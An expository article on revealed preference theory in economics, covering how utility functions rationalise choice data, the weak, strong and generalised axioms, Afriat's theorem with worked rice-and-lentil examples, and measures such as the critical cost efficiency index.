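# Rationalising choice data with utility functions, and what a fitted model explains

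## What it means to rationalise choices

A utility function gives every option a number, with higher numbers for better options. It rationalises a person's choices if, on each occasion, the option they chose has a number at least as high as that of any other option available. Economists use this idea to ask whether a record of behaviour, such as a year of grocery receipts, could have come from someone with one stable set of preferences. This question is the subject of revealed preference theory, which the American economist Paul Samuelson founded in 1938.

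Choices need only be consistent to be rationalised, whether or not the person's wants are sensible. If someone spends every penny on sweets, whatever they cost, a utility function that counts only sweets fits all of their purchases.

### Options, budgets and choices

A dataset is a finite list of observations, each giving the options available and the option chosen. The options can be dishes on a menu or bets in an experiment, but most of the theory was developed for shopping, where an option is a bundle, which lists the quantity of each good. Shopping is convenient to study because prices and a budget determine which bundles are available, so an observer who knows the prices and the total spent can work out everything else the shopper could have afforded.

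Suppose a shopper buys rice and lentils by the kilo. On the first visit, rice costs 1 and lentils cost 2, and the shopper buys 2 kilos of rice and 4 of lentils, written as the bundle (2, 4) at prices (1, 2). On the second visit, the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys 4 kilos of rice and 2 of lentils, written as (4, 2) at prices (2, 1). Multiplying prices by quantities gives the cost of each bundle at each visit's prices.

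| | Cost of (2, 4) | Cost of (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| First visit, prices (1, 2) | 10 (bought) | 8 |
| Second visit, prices (2, 1) | 8 | 10 (bought) |

On each of the two visits, the shopper paid 10 for one bundle when the bundle bought on the other visit would have cost 8.

One bundle is revealed preferred to another when the shopper chose it and could have afforded the other. It is strictly revealed preferred when the other cost less. So (2, 4) is strictly revealed preferred to (4, 2) on the first visit, and the reverse holds on the second.

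Economists model the preferences behind purchases as a preference relation, which ranks options by whether one is "at least as good as" another. The relation must be complete, meaning that it ranks any two options against each other. It must also be transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

A utility function turns such a ranking into numbers, and only the order of the numbers matters. For example, multiplying the kilos of rice by the kilos of lentils gives one utility function, and squaring the result gives another. Squaring changes the gaps between the numbers but keeps the ranking of bundles the same, so both functions imply the same choices between bundles.

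Every utility function yields a preference relation in this way, but some preference relations have no utility function. For example, a shopper might always prefer the bundle with more rice, however small the difference, and compare lentils only when the amounts of rice are equal. That ranking is complete and transitive, but there aren't enough real numbers to represent it. *History of consumer demand theory 1871-1971* (Moscati, 2005) recounts that Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen drew attention to such preferences in 1954, and that Gérard Debreu gave conditions in the same year under which a continuous utility function exists.

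With these terms in hand, the definition of rationalising fits on one line. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, write pᵗ for the prices at observation t, xᵗ for the bundle chosen, and p·x for the cost of bundle x at prices p. A utility function U rationalises the dataset if, for every observation t and every bundle y,

pᵗ·xᵗ ≥ pᵗ·y implies U(xᵗ) ≥ U(y).

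The chosen bundle is at least as good as every other bundle the shopper could have afforded. Ties are allowed, and they matter a great deal.

### Why more has to be better

A utility function U that gives the number 7 to every bundle rationalises the rice and lentil purchases, because each chosen bundle scores at least as high as everything affordable. It would rationalise any other purchases just as well, since a shopper who is indifferent between all bundles might choose any of them. As Dziewulski and colleagues note, the hypothesis that people maximise utility therefore has no testable implications until the economist assumes something more about the utility function.

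Even if we ban constant functions, some utility function still fits any dataset perfectly. One example gives the number 1 to each bundle that the shopper ever bought and 0 to all the rest. The hypothesis gets its content from an assumption about bundles that the shopper did not buy, usually that more is better. A utility function is increasing if a bundle with more of every good always gets a higher number, and a bundle with at least as much of every good never gets a lower one. A well-behaved utility function is increasing and also continuous, so it has no sudden jumps between neighbouring bundles.

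No increasing function can rationalise the two purchases. On the first visit the bundle (4, 2) would have left 2 unspent. With the full 10 the shopper could have had (5, 2.5), which contains more rice and more lentils than (4, 2). The shopper chose (2, 4) instead, so

U(2, 4) ≥ U(5, 2.5) > U(4, 2).

The first step holds because U has to rationalise the choice, and the second because more is better. On the second visit the same reasoning runs the other way. The shopper could have afforded (2.5, 5), which contains more of both goods than (2, 4), and so

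U(4, 2) ≥ U(2.5, 5) > U(2, 4).

U would have to assign each bundle a higher number than the other, which is impossible. This argument assumes only that U is increasing, so no increasing utility function can rationalise these choices.

A second shopper faces the same prices and also spends 10 on each visit, but buys (5, 2.5) on the first and (2.5, 5) on the second. Each bundle would have cost 12.5 on the visit when the shopper bought the other, so the shopper could not have afforded it. The purchases therefore reveal no preference between the two bundles, and they do not contradict each other. The function that multiplies the quantity of rice by the quantity of lentils rationalises both choices. On each visit, the chosen bundle scores 12.5, the highest score possible on a budget of 10.

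"More is better" is a claim about tastes, and it can be false, for example when people are full. The argument needs only a weaker assumption, which economists call local non-satiation. It says that close to any bundle there is another that the shopper likes better. If the rejected bundle costs less than the shopper's budget, then every bundle close enough to it is also affordable, including one the shopper likes better than it, which gives the same contradiction. Where options have no quantities, as with dishes on a menu, the researcher needs a different assumption, such as that the diner strictly prefers the dish ordered to the others. Every test of utility maximisation relies on some such assumption, so a test can in principle fail because the assumption is false, even if the shopper does maximise utility.

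### From Samuelson to Varian

Early demand theorists treated utility as a quantity of satisfaction, and economists only later asked whether a utility function could rationalise choice data. According to Moscati, William Stanley Jevons conceded in 1871 that nobody could measure utility, but wrote his equations as if it were measurable. After 1900 Vilfredo Pareto argued that demand theory needed only a ranking of options, and John Hicks's *Value and Capital* (1939) made this view standard.

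In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, Samuelson (1970) described the utility theory of the years before the mid-1930s as close to "a sterile tautology". Economists held that people act to maximise their utility. When asked what utility was, they answered that people would not have acted as they did unless doing so maximised their satisfaction. That answer fits any behaviour, just as the constant utility function does. Samuelson wanted to know which facts about prices and quantities would show the theory to be wrong.

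By Samuelson's own account, the answer came out of a classroom argument. He had drawn indifference curves, which join bundles that a consumer likes equally, with the usual inward bow. His teacher Gottfried Haberler objected, and Samuelson replied that if the curves bowed the other way, the index numbers in Haberler's own doctoral thesis were no good. These index numbers compare what two bundles cost at the same prices, and Samuelson then realised that they gave him a test needing only two observations. For each observation, the test takes the cost of the bundle not bought divided by the cost of the bundle bought. If both ratios are below one, the consumer is not maximising utility. For the shopper with the rice and lentils, both ratios are 8/10.

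This became the weak axiom of revealed preference, or WARP, which says that if one bundle is revealed preferred to a different one, the second cannot be revealed preferred to the first. In his 1938 note Samuelson hoped for a theory of consumer behaviour "freed from any vestigial traces of the utility concept". On Moscati's reading, Samuelson did not reject the results of utility theory but thought he could reach them more directly from an assumption about behaviour. The weak axiom yields all but one of the restrictions that utility maximisation places on demand. The missing restriction is needed to guarantee that the demand can be derived from a utility function.

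With two goods, the weak axiom is enough to ensure that a utility function can rationalise a consumer's choices. With more goods, a consumer can obey the axiom and still choose in a longer cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. Samuelson suspected that ruling out these cycles would be enough for any number of goods, but he could not prove it, even with help from leading mathematicians, and left the conjecture out of his published work. Hendrik Houthakker proved it in 1950, showing that a consumer whose choices never form a cycle behaves exactly as if maximising a utility function. The condition is now called the strong axiom, or SARP. Samuelson's programme began as an attempt to do without utility, but Houthakker's proof showed that it puts the same restrictions on demand as utility theory.

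As Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) point out in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, both economists assumed that the observer knows the consumer's entire demand function, meaning what the consumer would buy at every combination of prices and income. Nobody has such a record, so neither result applied directly to real purchase data. Sydney Afriat started from what researchers do have, a finite list of purchases. In *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, which circulated as a discussion paper in 1964 and appeared in a journal in 1967, he examined when some utility function fits such a list. His condition, now known as the generalised axiom, or GARP, is a slightly relaxed form of the strong axiom.

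Afriat's paper was difficult to read, and Demuynck and Hjertstrand credit Erwin Diewert in 1973 and Hal Varian in 1982 with making the approach more transparent and supplying complete proofs. Varian's *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (1982) turned it into a working method. He showed how to test data for consistency with utility maximisation, recover the preferences behind them and forecast demand, all without assuming a particular formula for utility. Samuelson had earlier wanted to derive the laws of demand without mentioning utility, whereas Afriat and Varian looked for a utility function that would fit a list of purchases.

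### What a violation reveals and what a fit explains

Most statistical work on demand adds a random error term to the economic model to absorb whatever the theory leaves unexplained. The combined model can then accommodate any data (Crawford and De Rock, 2013, *Empirical Revealed Preference*). Revealed preference tests largely do without error terms. In their basic form, they check whether some well-behaved utility function fits every observation. If none does, the data contain a violation, which is a circle of revealed preferences that no such function can produce. The rice and lentil purchases form the shortest possible such circle.

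The test detects the violation but does not identify its cause, and the four numbers in the table are compatible with four explanations. The shopper may have decided badly and paid 10 for something they should have recognised as worth less. There may have been a slip, such as a clerk recording the wrong quantity, or the shopper misreading a label or picking up the wrong bag. The economist may have the wrong model of the shopper, who might be buying for two people with different tastes or might care about something besides kilos of food. Or the shopper's tastes may have varied between the visits, and each purchase was the best one at the time.

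The second shopper's purchases pass, so we can ask what a utility function that fits them explains. One function that fits multiplies rice by lentils. Another takes the smaller of two sums: rice plus twice the lentils, and twice the rice plus the lentils. The two functions differ on bundles that the shopper never bought. For example, at the first visit's prices, the bundle (4, 3) costs 10, the same as the shopper's actual purchase. The first function ranks it below that purchase, with a score of 12 against 12.5, while the second ranks the two as equally good. The two receipts give no reason to prefer either function.

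Even a unique fit would leave open what the fitted function describes. Samuelson remarked that a physicist can describe a ball rolling down a slope as if it were minimising a mathematical quantity, and nobody concludes that the ball deliberates. Shoppers deliberate at least sometimes, so the comparison settles little about them. On one view, the fitted function is only a compact summary of the choices. On another, it describes a state of mind that caused them. On a third, it describes a settled disposition to choose in certain ways, whatever goes on in the mind to produce it.

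## Which choice data a utility function can rationalise

A researcher with hundreds of choices to check needs a general condition that separates the records some utility function can rationalise from those that none can. The condition depends on whether the record lists every option the person would have accepted or only the one they took. Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2014), in *A Unified Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, observe that abstract theories of choice mostly assume the fuller record, that studies of consumption mostly assume the thinner one, and that the two lines of work have had little contact.

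### Choices from menus

A menu is any set of options that a person can choose from. Suppose a diner can have soup, salad or tripe and would be equally happy with soup or salad, but not with tripe. A full record of this choice lists both soup and salad. A preference relation rationalises such a record if and only if, on every menu, the listed options are all the best ones under that relation and no others. Total indifference no longer fits every record, because a diner indifferent between all three dishes would also have accepted the tripe.

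The economist Amartya Sen studied two conditions on records like this. The contraction condition, or property α, says that if someone accepts an option from a large menu, they also accept it from any smaller menu that still contains it. The expansion condition, or property β, says that if someone accepts two options from a small menu, then from any larger menu they accept both or neither.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest named Erna can take the last piece of fruit in the basket, an apple, or take nothing. She politely takes nothing, but she would have taken the apple if there had also been an orange. Erna breaks the contraction condition because she accepts the apple from the larger menu and refuses it from the smaller one. The expansion condition applies when friends can't decide between two restaurants within walking distance, then find that they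 have a car and can choose from a longer list. If one of the original two is still among their picks, the other must be as well.

Sen showed that the two conditions together are equivalent to the weak axiom. For menus, that axiom requires that someone who accepts A when B is available never accepts B and refuses A from another menu that contains both. In 1959 the American economist Kenneth Arrow showed that a record covering every finite menu obeys the weak axiom if and only if some complete and transitive preference relation rationalises it exactly. Sen later showed that the record need only cover all menus of two and three options (recounted in Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura, 2004, *Consistent Rationalizability*).

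Menus of three are needed because the weak axiom cannot rule out a cycle in choices from pairs alone. Suppose a record covers only pairs, and the person picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. No two of these menus share more than one option, so the choices cannot violate the weak axiom. If the record also covers the menu of all three, the person must accept at least one option from it. Suppose they accept A. They have then accepted A when C was available, but they accept only C from the pair of A and C, which violates the weak axiom.

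The weak axiom can fail because the ranking revealed by pairwise choices doesn't predict choices from larger sets, or because that ranking isn't transitive. *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (Schenone, 2023) gives an example of each. In the first, a shopper choosing between pairs of fruits picks apples over everything else, treats bananas and kiwis as equals, and picks either of them over dates. That ranking is complete and transitive, but it fails to predict that the shopper will accept apples or dates when offered all four fruits. In the second, a traveller picks Amsterdam over Brussels, treats Korea as equal to each of them, and accepts Amsterdam or Korea when offered all three. The traveller never accepts a destination that another available one beats, but no utility function fits, because Korea's utility would have to equal both Amsterdam's and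 Brussels's, which must differ.

Researchers can seldom observe choices from every pair and triple of options. In 1966 the economist Marcel Richter found a condition, which he called the congruence axiom, that works for any collection of menus. Suppose someone accepts A when B is available, accepts B when C is available, and so on down a chain that ends with Z. Under the axiom, whenever they accept Z from a menu that also contains A, they accept A too. A record satisfies the axiom if and only if some complete and transitive preference relation rationalises it exactly.

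One way to prove this is to link the choices into chains, which partially rank the options, and then fill in the missing comparisons. A theorem by Edward Szpilrajn guarantees that this is possible when the chains contain no contradictions. Following earlier work by Suzumura, Bossert and colleagues define a contradiction as any cycle that contains a strict preference. Someone with such a cycle would trade A for B, B for C, and so on, and at the end pay to get A back.

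Richter's theorem produces a ranking, but a ranking of infinitely many options may have no utility function, as with the shopper who always puts rice before lentils. With finitely many options, a utility function always exists, because each option's utility can be the number of options it beats. *A Comprehensive Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Nishimura, Ok and Quah, 2016) shows that, even with infinitely many options, a version of the congruence axiom guarantees a continuous utility function if the record covers finitely many menus and the options form a reasonably regular space.

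### Choices from budgets

A receipt shows only the bundle the shopper bought, and the shopper may have liked another affordable bundle equally well. So a researcher can treat a rejected bundle as worse only if it cost strictly less than the one bought.

For this reason the axioms for purchases distinguish bundles that cost the same from bundles that cost less. A revealed preference cycle is a list of observations in which the shopper could have afforded the next bundle each time, and on the last occasion could have afforded the first:

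p¹·x² ≤ p¹·x¹, p²·x³ ≤ p²·x², …, pᴷ·x¹ ≤ pᴷ·xᴷ.

The three axioms rule out different cycles, as *The quasi-convex Rockafellar theorem* (2026) sets out.

| Axiom | Cycles it forbids |
|---|---|
| WARP | Cycles of two different bundles |
| SARP | Cycles of any length, unless all the bundles are the same |
| GARP | Cycles of any length in which at least one bundle cost strictly less than the one bought |

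SARP and GARP differ in how they treat ties. Suppose rice and lentils both cost 1 per unit on two visits, and the shopper buys (4, 6) on one and (6, 4) on the other. Each bundle costs 10 on both visits, so each is revealed preferred to the other. WARP and SARP forbid this, but GARP allows it, and a utility function that adds the quantities of rice and lentils rationalises both purchases. SARP is the right axiom for testing a stronger hypothesis. Dziewulski and colleagues report that a dataset obeys SARP exactly when a well-behaved utility function fits it and has a single best bundle on every possible budget.

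The longer cycles that WARP does not rule out can arise only with three or more goods. Suppose a shopper buys one kilo of rice, then one of lentils, then one of beans, at these prices.

| | Rice (1, 0, 0) | Lentils (0, 1, 0) | Beans (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First visit, prices (2, 1, 3) | 2 (bought) | 1 | 3 |
| Second visit, prices (3, 2, 1) | 3 | 2 (bought) | 1 |
| Third visit, prices (1, 3, 2) | 1 | 3 | 2 (bought) |

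The shopper bought rice when lentils cost less, lentils when beans cost less, and beans when rice cost less. Any two of these purchases are consistent, so WARP holds. For example, rice was too expensive when the shopper bought lentils, so that purchase doesn't show a preference for lentils over rice. But the three purchases together form a cycle, so SARP and GARP fail. An increasing utility function would have to rank rice above lentils, lentils above beans, and beans above rice, which is impossible.

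The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Preferences* explains why the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP) does not guarantee that a utility function can rationalise a shopper's choices. WARP is enough when the record includes every menu of two or three options, but nobody has the resources to observe a shopper choosing from every pair and triple of bundles.

### Afriat's theorem

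An increasing utility function always produces purchases that obey GARP. Afriat's theorem says that the converse holds too. For any finite list of purchases at positive prices, these four statements are equivalent:

1. Some locally non-satiated preference relation rationalises the data.
2. The data satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one of each for every observation, such that for all observations s and t, uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ).
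4. Some continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function rationalises the data.

A utility function is concave if a mixture of two bundles always scores at least the corresponding average of their scores.

The inequalities in the third statement are the Afriat inequalities. In them, uₜ is the utility of the bundle bought on visit t, and λₜ is the utility of an extra unit of money on that visit. pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ) is how much more the bundle from visit s would have cost on visit t than the bundle bought. If it would have cost more, its utility can exceed that of the bundle bought by at most the utility of the extra money. If it would have cost less, its utility must be lower by at least the utility of the money saved.

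A strictly increasing function is locally non-satiated, so the fourth statement implies the first. The first implies the second because, in a forbidden cycle, each bundle would be at least as good as the next and one would be strictly better, so some bundle would be better than itself.

The hard step is getting from GARP to the numbers. Fostel, Scarf and Todd (2003), in *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem*, first give a simple argument for data without ties, where no other bundle costs the same as the one bought. At least one purchase must have been made when the shopper could afford none of the other bundles. Otherwise, we could go from each bundle to another that cost less when the first was bought, and eventually return to a bundle already visited, forming a cycle that GARP forbids.

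If we already have numbers for every purchase except the bottom one, we can give that purchase a utility low enough to satisfy every inequality that limits it from above. The other bundles' utilities may then be too high relative to it. But all of those bundles were too expensive on the visit when the bottom purchase was made, so a large enough λ for that visit satisfies the remaining inequalities. Starting from one purchase and adding the others one at a time, we get numbers for the whole dataset.

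This argument fails when there are ties, because multiplying a cost difference of zero by a larger λ still gives zero. Fostel and colleagues note that Afriat's original induction was correct only without ties. Diewert and Varian fixed it with more complicated inductions, and Fostel and colleagues found a version that still adds one purchase at a time.

Once we have the numbers, the utility function follows. Each observation defines a plane over the space of bundles,

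uₜ + λₜ pᵗ·(x − xᵗ),

and the utility of a bundle x is the height of the lowest plane above it. Each plane rises as quantities rise, so their minimum does too, and a minimum of planes is always continuous and concave.

For example, a shopper buys (4, 3) at prices (1, 2), spending 10, and then (4, 1) at prices (2, 1), spending 9. On the first visit, (4, 1) would have cost 6, 4 less than the shopper spent. On the second, (4, 3) would have cost 11, 2 more than the shopper spent. So (4, 3) is strictly revealed preferred to (4, 1), and GARP holds because (4, 1) is not revealed preferred to (4, 3).

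The bottom purchase is (4, 1). Start with the other one and set u₁ = 0 and λ₁ = 1. The inequality for the cheaper bundle then reads u₂ ≤ 0 + 1 × (−4), so u₂ = −4 will do. The remaining inequality is 0 ≤ −4 + λ₂ × 2, and λ₂ = 2 is just large enough. Writing r for kilos of rice and l for kilos of lentils, the two planes are

- 0 + 1 × (r + 2l − 10) = r + 2l − 10, and
- −4 + 2 × (2r + l − 9) = 4r + 2l − 22.

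U(r, l) is the smaller of the two planes' heights at (r, l). Both planes have height 0 at (4, 3) and height −4 at (4, 1). Every bundle affordable on the first visit satisfies r + 2l ≤ 10, so its utility is at most 0, which (4, 3) achieves. Every bundle affordable on the second visit satisfies 2r + l ≤ 9, so its utility is at most 2 × 9 − 22 = −4, which (4, 1) achieves. U therefore rationalises both purchases.

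### Checking GARP by computer

The number of possible cycles grows exponentially with the number of purchases, so checking them one by one soon becomes impractical. Varian's method instead uses a table with a row and a column for each purchase. The computer marks every case where one bundle is revealed preferred to another. It then adds the indirect links, so if A is marked as preferred to B and B to C, it also marks A as preferred to C. The completed table is called the transitive closure. Finally, the computer looks for a pair where A is marked as preferred to B but B is strictly revealed preferred to A. The data satisfy GARP if there is no such pair.

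The computer records that rice is revealed preferred to lentils and lentils to beans, then infers that rice is revealed preferred to beans. But rice cost less than beans when the shopper bought beans, so the purchases violate GARP. The number of elementary steps grows with n³ for n purchases, so 100 purchases take about a million steps.

The alternative is to look for the Afriat numbers directly. The inequalities are linear in the unknowns uₜ and λₜ, so a standard linear programme can either solve them or show that they have no solution. The programme requires each λₜ to be at least 1. This doesn't exclude any data for which the inequalities can be solved, since multiplying all the numbers in a solution by the same positive constant gives another solution. Diewert proposed this method, which Fostel and colleagues consider computationally burdensome. Their own inductive proof also gives a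 way to find the numbers in about n³ steps.

Either check gives a yes or a no, but doesn't measure how badly the data fail. Work on measuring this still produces new versions of the theorem. *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index* (2026), for example, introduces a combinatorial form of the Afriat inequalities and a method for finding the largest part of a dataset that some utility function can rationalise.

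### What the purchases leave open

Afriat's theorem requires only a very weak assumption about preferences, local non-satiation. If any preference that satisfies it fits a finite list of purchases at fixed prices, a concave utility function fits the list too. Such a list therefore can't show that a shopper's utility function isn't concave.

Suppose a shopper dislikes mixing two foods, and the utility of a bundle is the sum of the squares of the two quantities. If both foods cost 1 a kilo and the shopper has 10 to spend, 10 kilos of rice gives a utility of 100, while 5 kilos of each food gives 50. Whatever the prices, the shopper spends everything on the cheaper food. Someone who doesn't mind mixing and cares only about the total weight could make all the same purchases. The purchases therefore don't reveal the dislike of mixing, which concerns bundles the shopper never has a reason to buy.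 Samuelson wrote in 1950 that such points are "shrouded in eternal darkness".

In *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'*, Polisson and Renou (2016) trace the result to the freedom to choose the utility numbers. In their example, a consumer buys (4, 1) at prices (1, 2), (2, 2) at prices (2, 2) and (2, 1) at prices (2, 1), and prefers them in that order. The consumer could have afforded (3, 1) when buying (2, 2), so (2, 2) is at least as good as (3, 1). Since (3, 1) lies halfway between (4, 1) and (2, 1), a concave function must give it at least the average of their scores. The rise in score from (2, 2) to (4, 1) can therefore be no larger than the rise from (2, 1) to (2, 2). Scores of 0, 1 and 3, from worst to best, break this rule, but scores of 0, ½ and ¾ satisfy it and keep the same order. Since only the order matters, a suitable set of scores always exists for a finite dataset.

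Data can satisfy GARP and SARP and still rule out smooth indifference curves. For example, if a shopper buys (3, 3) both at prices (1, 2) and at prices (2, 1), every utility function that fits has an indifference curve with a kink at (3, 3). A smooth curve would have only one slope there, which could not match both price ratios.

Different Afriat numbers can also give utility functions that rank the same two bundles differently. In the worked example, any λ₂ of 2 or more satisfies the inequalities. With λ₂ = 2, the bundle (3, 4) has a utility of −2, lower than the 0 of (4, 3). With λ₂ = 5, the second plane becomes 10r + 5l − 49, and (3, 4) has a utility of 1, higher than that of (4, 3).

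Even the utility function's ranking of the purchased bundles can be arbitrary. Fostel and colleagues warn against reading much into the function that the theorem supplies. If, at each purchase, the shopper could not have afforded any of the other bundles in the data, then Afriat numbers exist for every ranking of the purchases. This was true of the earlier shopper who bought (5, 2.5) and (2.5, 5). One utility function ranks the rice-heavy bundle higher, another ranks the lentil-heavy bundle higher, and both fit the receipts.

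The data still put bounds on the shopper's preferences. For the purchases of (4, 3) and (4, 1), consider the bundle (2, 5). It would have cost 12 on the first visit, so the shopper could not have afforded it instead of (4, 3). But it would have cost 9 on the second visit, when the shopper could have afforded it and chose (4, 1), so (4, 1) is at least as good. Since (4, 3) is strictly better than (4, 1), it is also better than (2, 5), and every increasing function that fits the purchases gives it a higher utility. No such chain connects (4, 3) with (3, 4), which cost too much on both visits. Nishimura and colleagues showed in 2014 that if a researcher assumes only that utility is continuous and increasing, the preferences that can be recovered are the ones given by direct and indirect revealed preference.

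### Infinite data, whole units and nonlinear prices

Real datasets are finite, but a demand function describes infinitely many choices. *A Characterization of Rationalizable Consumer Behavior* (Reny, 2014) proved that GARP is necessary and sufficient for a utility function to rationalise infinitely many choices too. So if no utility function can produce a given demand function, some finite set of purchases from it would be enough to show this.

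With infinite data, though, continuity and concavity of the fitted function become assumptions that the purchases can contradict. Dziewulski and colleagues adapt an example from Reny in which a consumer buys (1, 0) at prices (1, 1) and then, at prices (1, 2), an endless series of bundles (3/t, 1 − 2/t) for t = 2, 3, 4 and so on. Each bundle in the series costs more than the ones before it and is revealed preferred to them and to (1, 0). The series approaches (0, 1). The consumer could have bought (0, 1) instead of (1, 0), so cannot prefer it. Utility has to rise along the series and then drop at its end, so no continuous function fits.

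When goods come in whole units, a shopper can maximise utility and still violate GARP. Suppose someone buys one apple and no pear at prices (3, 2), and one pear and no apple at prices (2, 3). They bought the more expensive fruit both times, which violates GARP. But 3 buys only one piece of fruit at either set of prices, so a person who just wants as many pieces as possible gains nothing by choosing the cheaper fruit and saving 1. The argument for GARP depends on the shopper being able to spend that change on something they want. Polisson and Quah showed in 2013 that GARP applies again if the shopper can also buy some divisible good, even one that the researcher never observes.

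Prices can also depend on quantity, as with bulk discounts. Forges and Minelli showed in 2009 that Afriat's theorem largely still holds if the actual cost of each bundle replaces the sum of prices times quantities. GARP still guarantees a continuous and strictly increasing utility function, but not always a concave one, because a curved budget line can touch parts of an indifference curve that a straight one cannot. Preferences are convex if mixing two equally good bundles never makes the consumer worse off. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) shows that GARP still guarantees convex preferences when the unaffordable bundles form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two unaffordable bundles is also unaffordable. Budgets with bulk discounts typically meet this condition.

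### Special forms of utility

Economists often assume more about a utility function than that it is increasing. They may assume that a household's tastes don't change as it gets richer, or that an investor weighs payoffs by their probabilities. Each assumption restricts the utility function, so the data must pass a stricter test. If a dataset passes GARP but fails the stricter test, the particular form is wrong, but utility maximisation may still be right.

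The simplest extra assumption is that money is always worth the same to the shopper, so that every λₜ in the Afriat inequalities is equal. Utility is then quasilinear, which means it is the value of the goods plus the value of the money left over. The purchases of (4, 3) and (4, 1) fail this test. They cost 19 in total, but the shopper could have bought the same two bundles for 6 + 11 = 17 by swapping the two visits, and would have done so if money had been worth the same on both. In general, the test requires that no reshuffling of the bundles between visits would reduce the total cost. Sákovics (2012), in *Revealed cardinal preference*, argues that this condition should replace GARP in empirical work, because the value of money is roughly constant in the short run. That reason applies better to a few weeks of groceries than to purchases made years apart.

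Utility is homothetic if a larger budget only scales the shopper's bundle up and leaves its proportions the same. Dziewulski and colleagues credit Varian with the test for this in 1983. A homothetic shopper's utility can be numbered so that doubling a bundle doubles its utility, so the best bundle is the one with the most utility per unit of money. For the same two purchases, the first visit implies that U(4, 1)/U(4, 3) is at most 6/10, and the second that U(4, 3)/U(4, 1) is at most 11/9. The product of the two utility ratios is 1, but the product of their upper limits is about 0.73, so no homothetic function fits. In general, the data pass the test if this product of cost ratios is at least 1 around every cycle of observations.

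Weak separability means that the shopper's ranking of one group of goods, such as foods, does not depend on the quantities of the others, such as fuel. The food purchases must then satisfy GARP by themselves. The whole dataset must also satisfy GARP when a single good replaces all the food, with the food's Afriat number uₜ as its quantity and 1/λₜ as its price. Many sets of Afriat numbers fit the food purchases, but some may fail this second check, so the researcher has to search for a set that passes. Cherchye and colleagues showed in 2015 how to do this search with an integer programme, which is a harder kind of problem than a linear one.

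For choices under risk, the goods are payments in different states of the world. Expected utility adds up the utility of the payment in each state, weighted by the state's probability, and uses the same utility function for money in every state. Dziewulski and colleagues use a single purchase to show that this is a stricter requirement than GARP. Two states are equally likely, a payment of 1 costs 2 in the first state and 1 in the second, and the consumer buys only a payment of 1 in the first state. One purchase always satisfies GARP. But the same money would have bought a payment of 2 in the second state, so a consumer who maximises expected utility and prefers more money would not have made this purchase.

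Concavity is also a real restriction under expected utility. Polisson and Renou point out that the numbers in an expected utility function are fixed except for their zero and unit, so a researcher can no longer respace them at will. A concave function for money means that the person is averse to risk, and choice data can contradict that. Green and Srivastava (1986) gave a test for expected utility with concavity, and Polisson, Quah and Renou (2020) gave one without it. Echenique and Saito (2015) dealt with the case where the researcher doesn't know the probabilities the person has in mind.

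Exponential discounting applies the same utility function to consumption in every period and shrinks its weight by a constant factor for each period of delay. Echenique, Imai and Saito characterised the data that fit this model in 2019, and the conditions go beyond the absence of cycles. Suppose X and Y are two consumption plans for everything from tomorrow onwards. Someone chooses 5 today followed by X over 6 today followed by Y, and also 6 today followed by X over 5 today followed by Y. Adding the two comparisons cancels the utility of today's consumption, so an exponential discounter must prefer X to Y. The same person then chooses 1 today followed by Y over 2 today followed by X, and 2 today followed by Y over 1 today followed by X. By the same reasoning, an exponential discounter must prefer Y to X. The four choices involve eight different streams of consumption, so they contain no cycle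 and some utility function can rationalise them, but exponential discounting cannot.

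## Measuring how far choices are from utility maximisation

A shopper who maximises utility on 49 visits and picks up the wrong bag on the fiftieth can fail GARP. Someone who fills a basket at random on all fifty visits will probably fail too, and if both fail, the test does not distinguish between them. Dean (2015), in *Testing for Rationality*, calls it an unpleasant fact that real data almost always violate GARP, sometimes because of a single mistake.

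Economists therefore also measure the size of the failure. In *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models* (1990), Varian argued that nobody should expect exact maximisation, and that "nearly optimizing behavior" is just as good for most purposes. A statistical test doesn't settle whether people come close, because with enough data it will reject maximisation even when the departure is trivial, so Varian preferred to measure how much the departure costs.

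### Shrinking the budgets

Afriat proposed the most widely used measure, the critical cost efficiency index or CCEI, in the early 1970s. It works by discounting the evidence from each purchase. At an efficiency level e of 0.9, a shopper who spends 10 reveals a preference only over bundles that cost up to 9. In symbols, xᵗ is revealed preferred to xˢ at level e if

pᵗ·xˢ ≤ e pᵗ·xᵗ.

As e falls, comparisons drop out and the cycles disappear with them. The CCEI is the highest level below which no violation remains.

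The shopper in the first rice and lentil example bought (2, 4) at prices (1, 2) and (4, 2) at prices (2, 1), each time paying 10 when the other bundle would have cost 8. At any e above 0.8, each bundle is strictly revealed preferred to the other. At 0.8 both comparisons become ties, which GARP allows, so the CCEI is 0.8. For larger datasets, a computer tries e = ½, then ¾ if the data pass GARP or ¼ if they fail. Each try halves the remaining range, so seven GARP checks find the CCEI to within 0.01.

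Varian's index gives each purchase its own efficiency level, which helps show which purchases caused the violations, as a single e for the whole dataset can't. The levels must be as close to 1 as possible while still removing the violations. One way to do this is to minimise the sum of their squared distances from 1. In the example, lowering one of the two levels to just under 0.8 is enough, and the other can stay at 1.

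The difference between a single CCEI and a separate level for each week matters in longer records. In *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests* (1990), Varian examined seven weeks of purchases by 38 long-term patients at Central Islip State Hospital, who earned tokens and spent them on goods such as cigarettes and candy. The patient with the lowest CCEI, 0.81, had separate levels of 0.81 in one week, 0.99 in another and 1 in the other five.

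### Counting choices, money and missed options

Houtman and Maks (1985) proposed finding the largest subset of the data that satisfies GARP. Their index is the share of observations in that subset. In the example, either purchase is consistent by itself, so the index is 1/2. If removing one of a shopper's fifty purchases is enough to make the rest consistent, the index is 49/50, however much money the mistake wasted.

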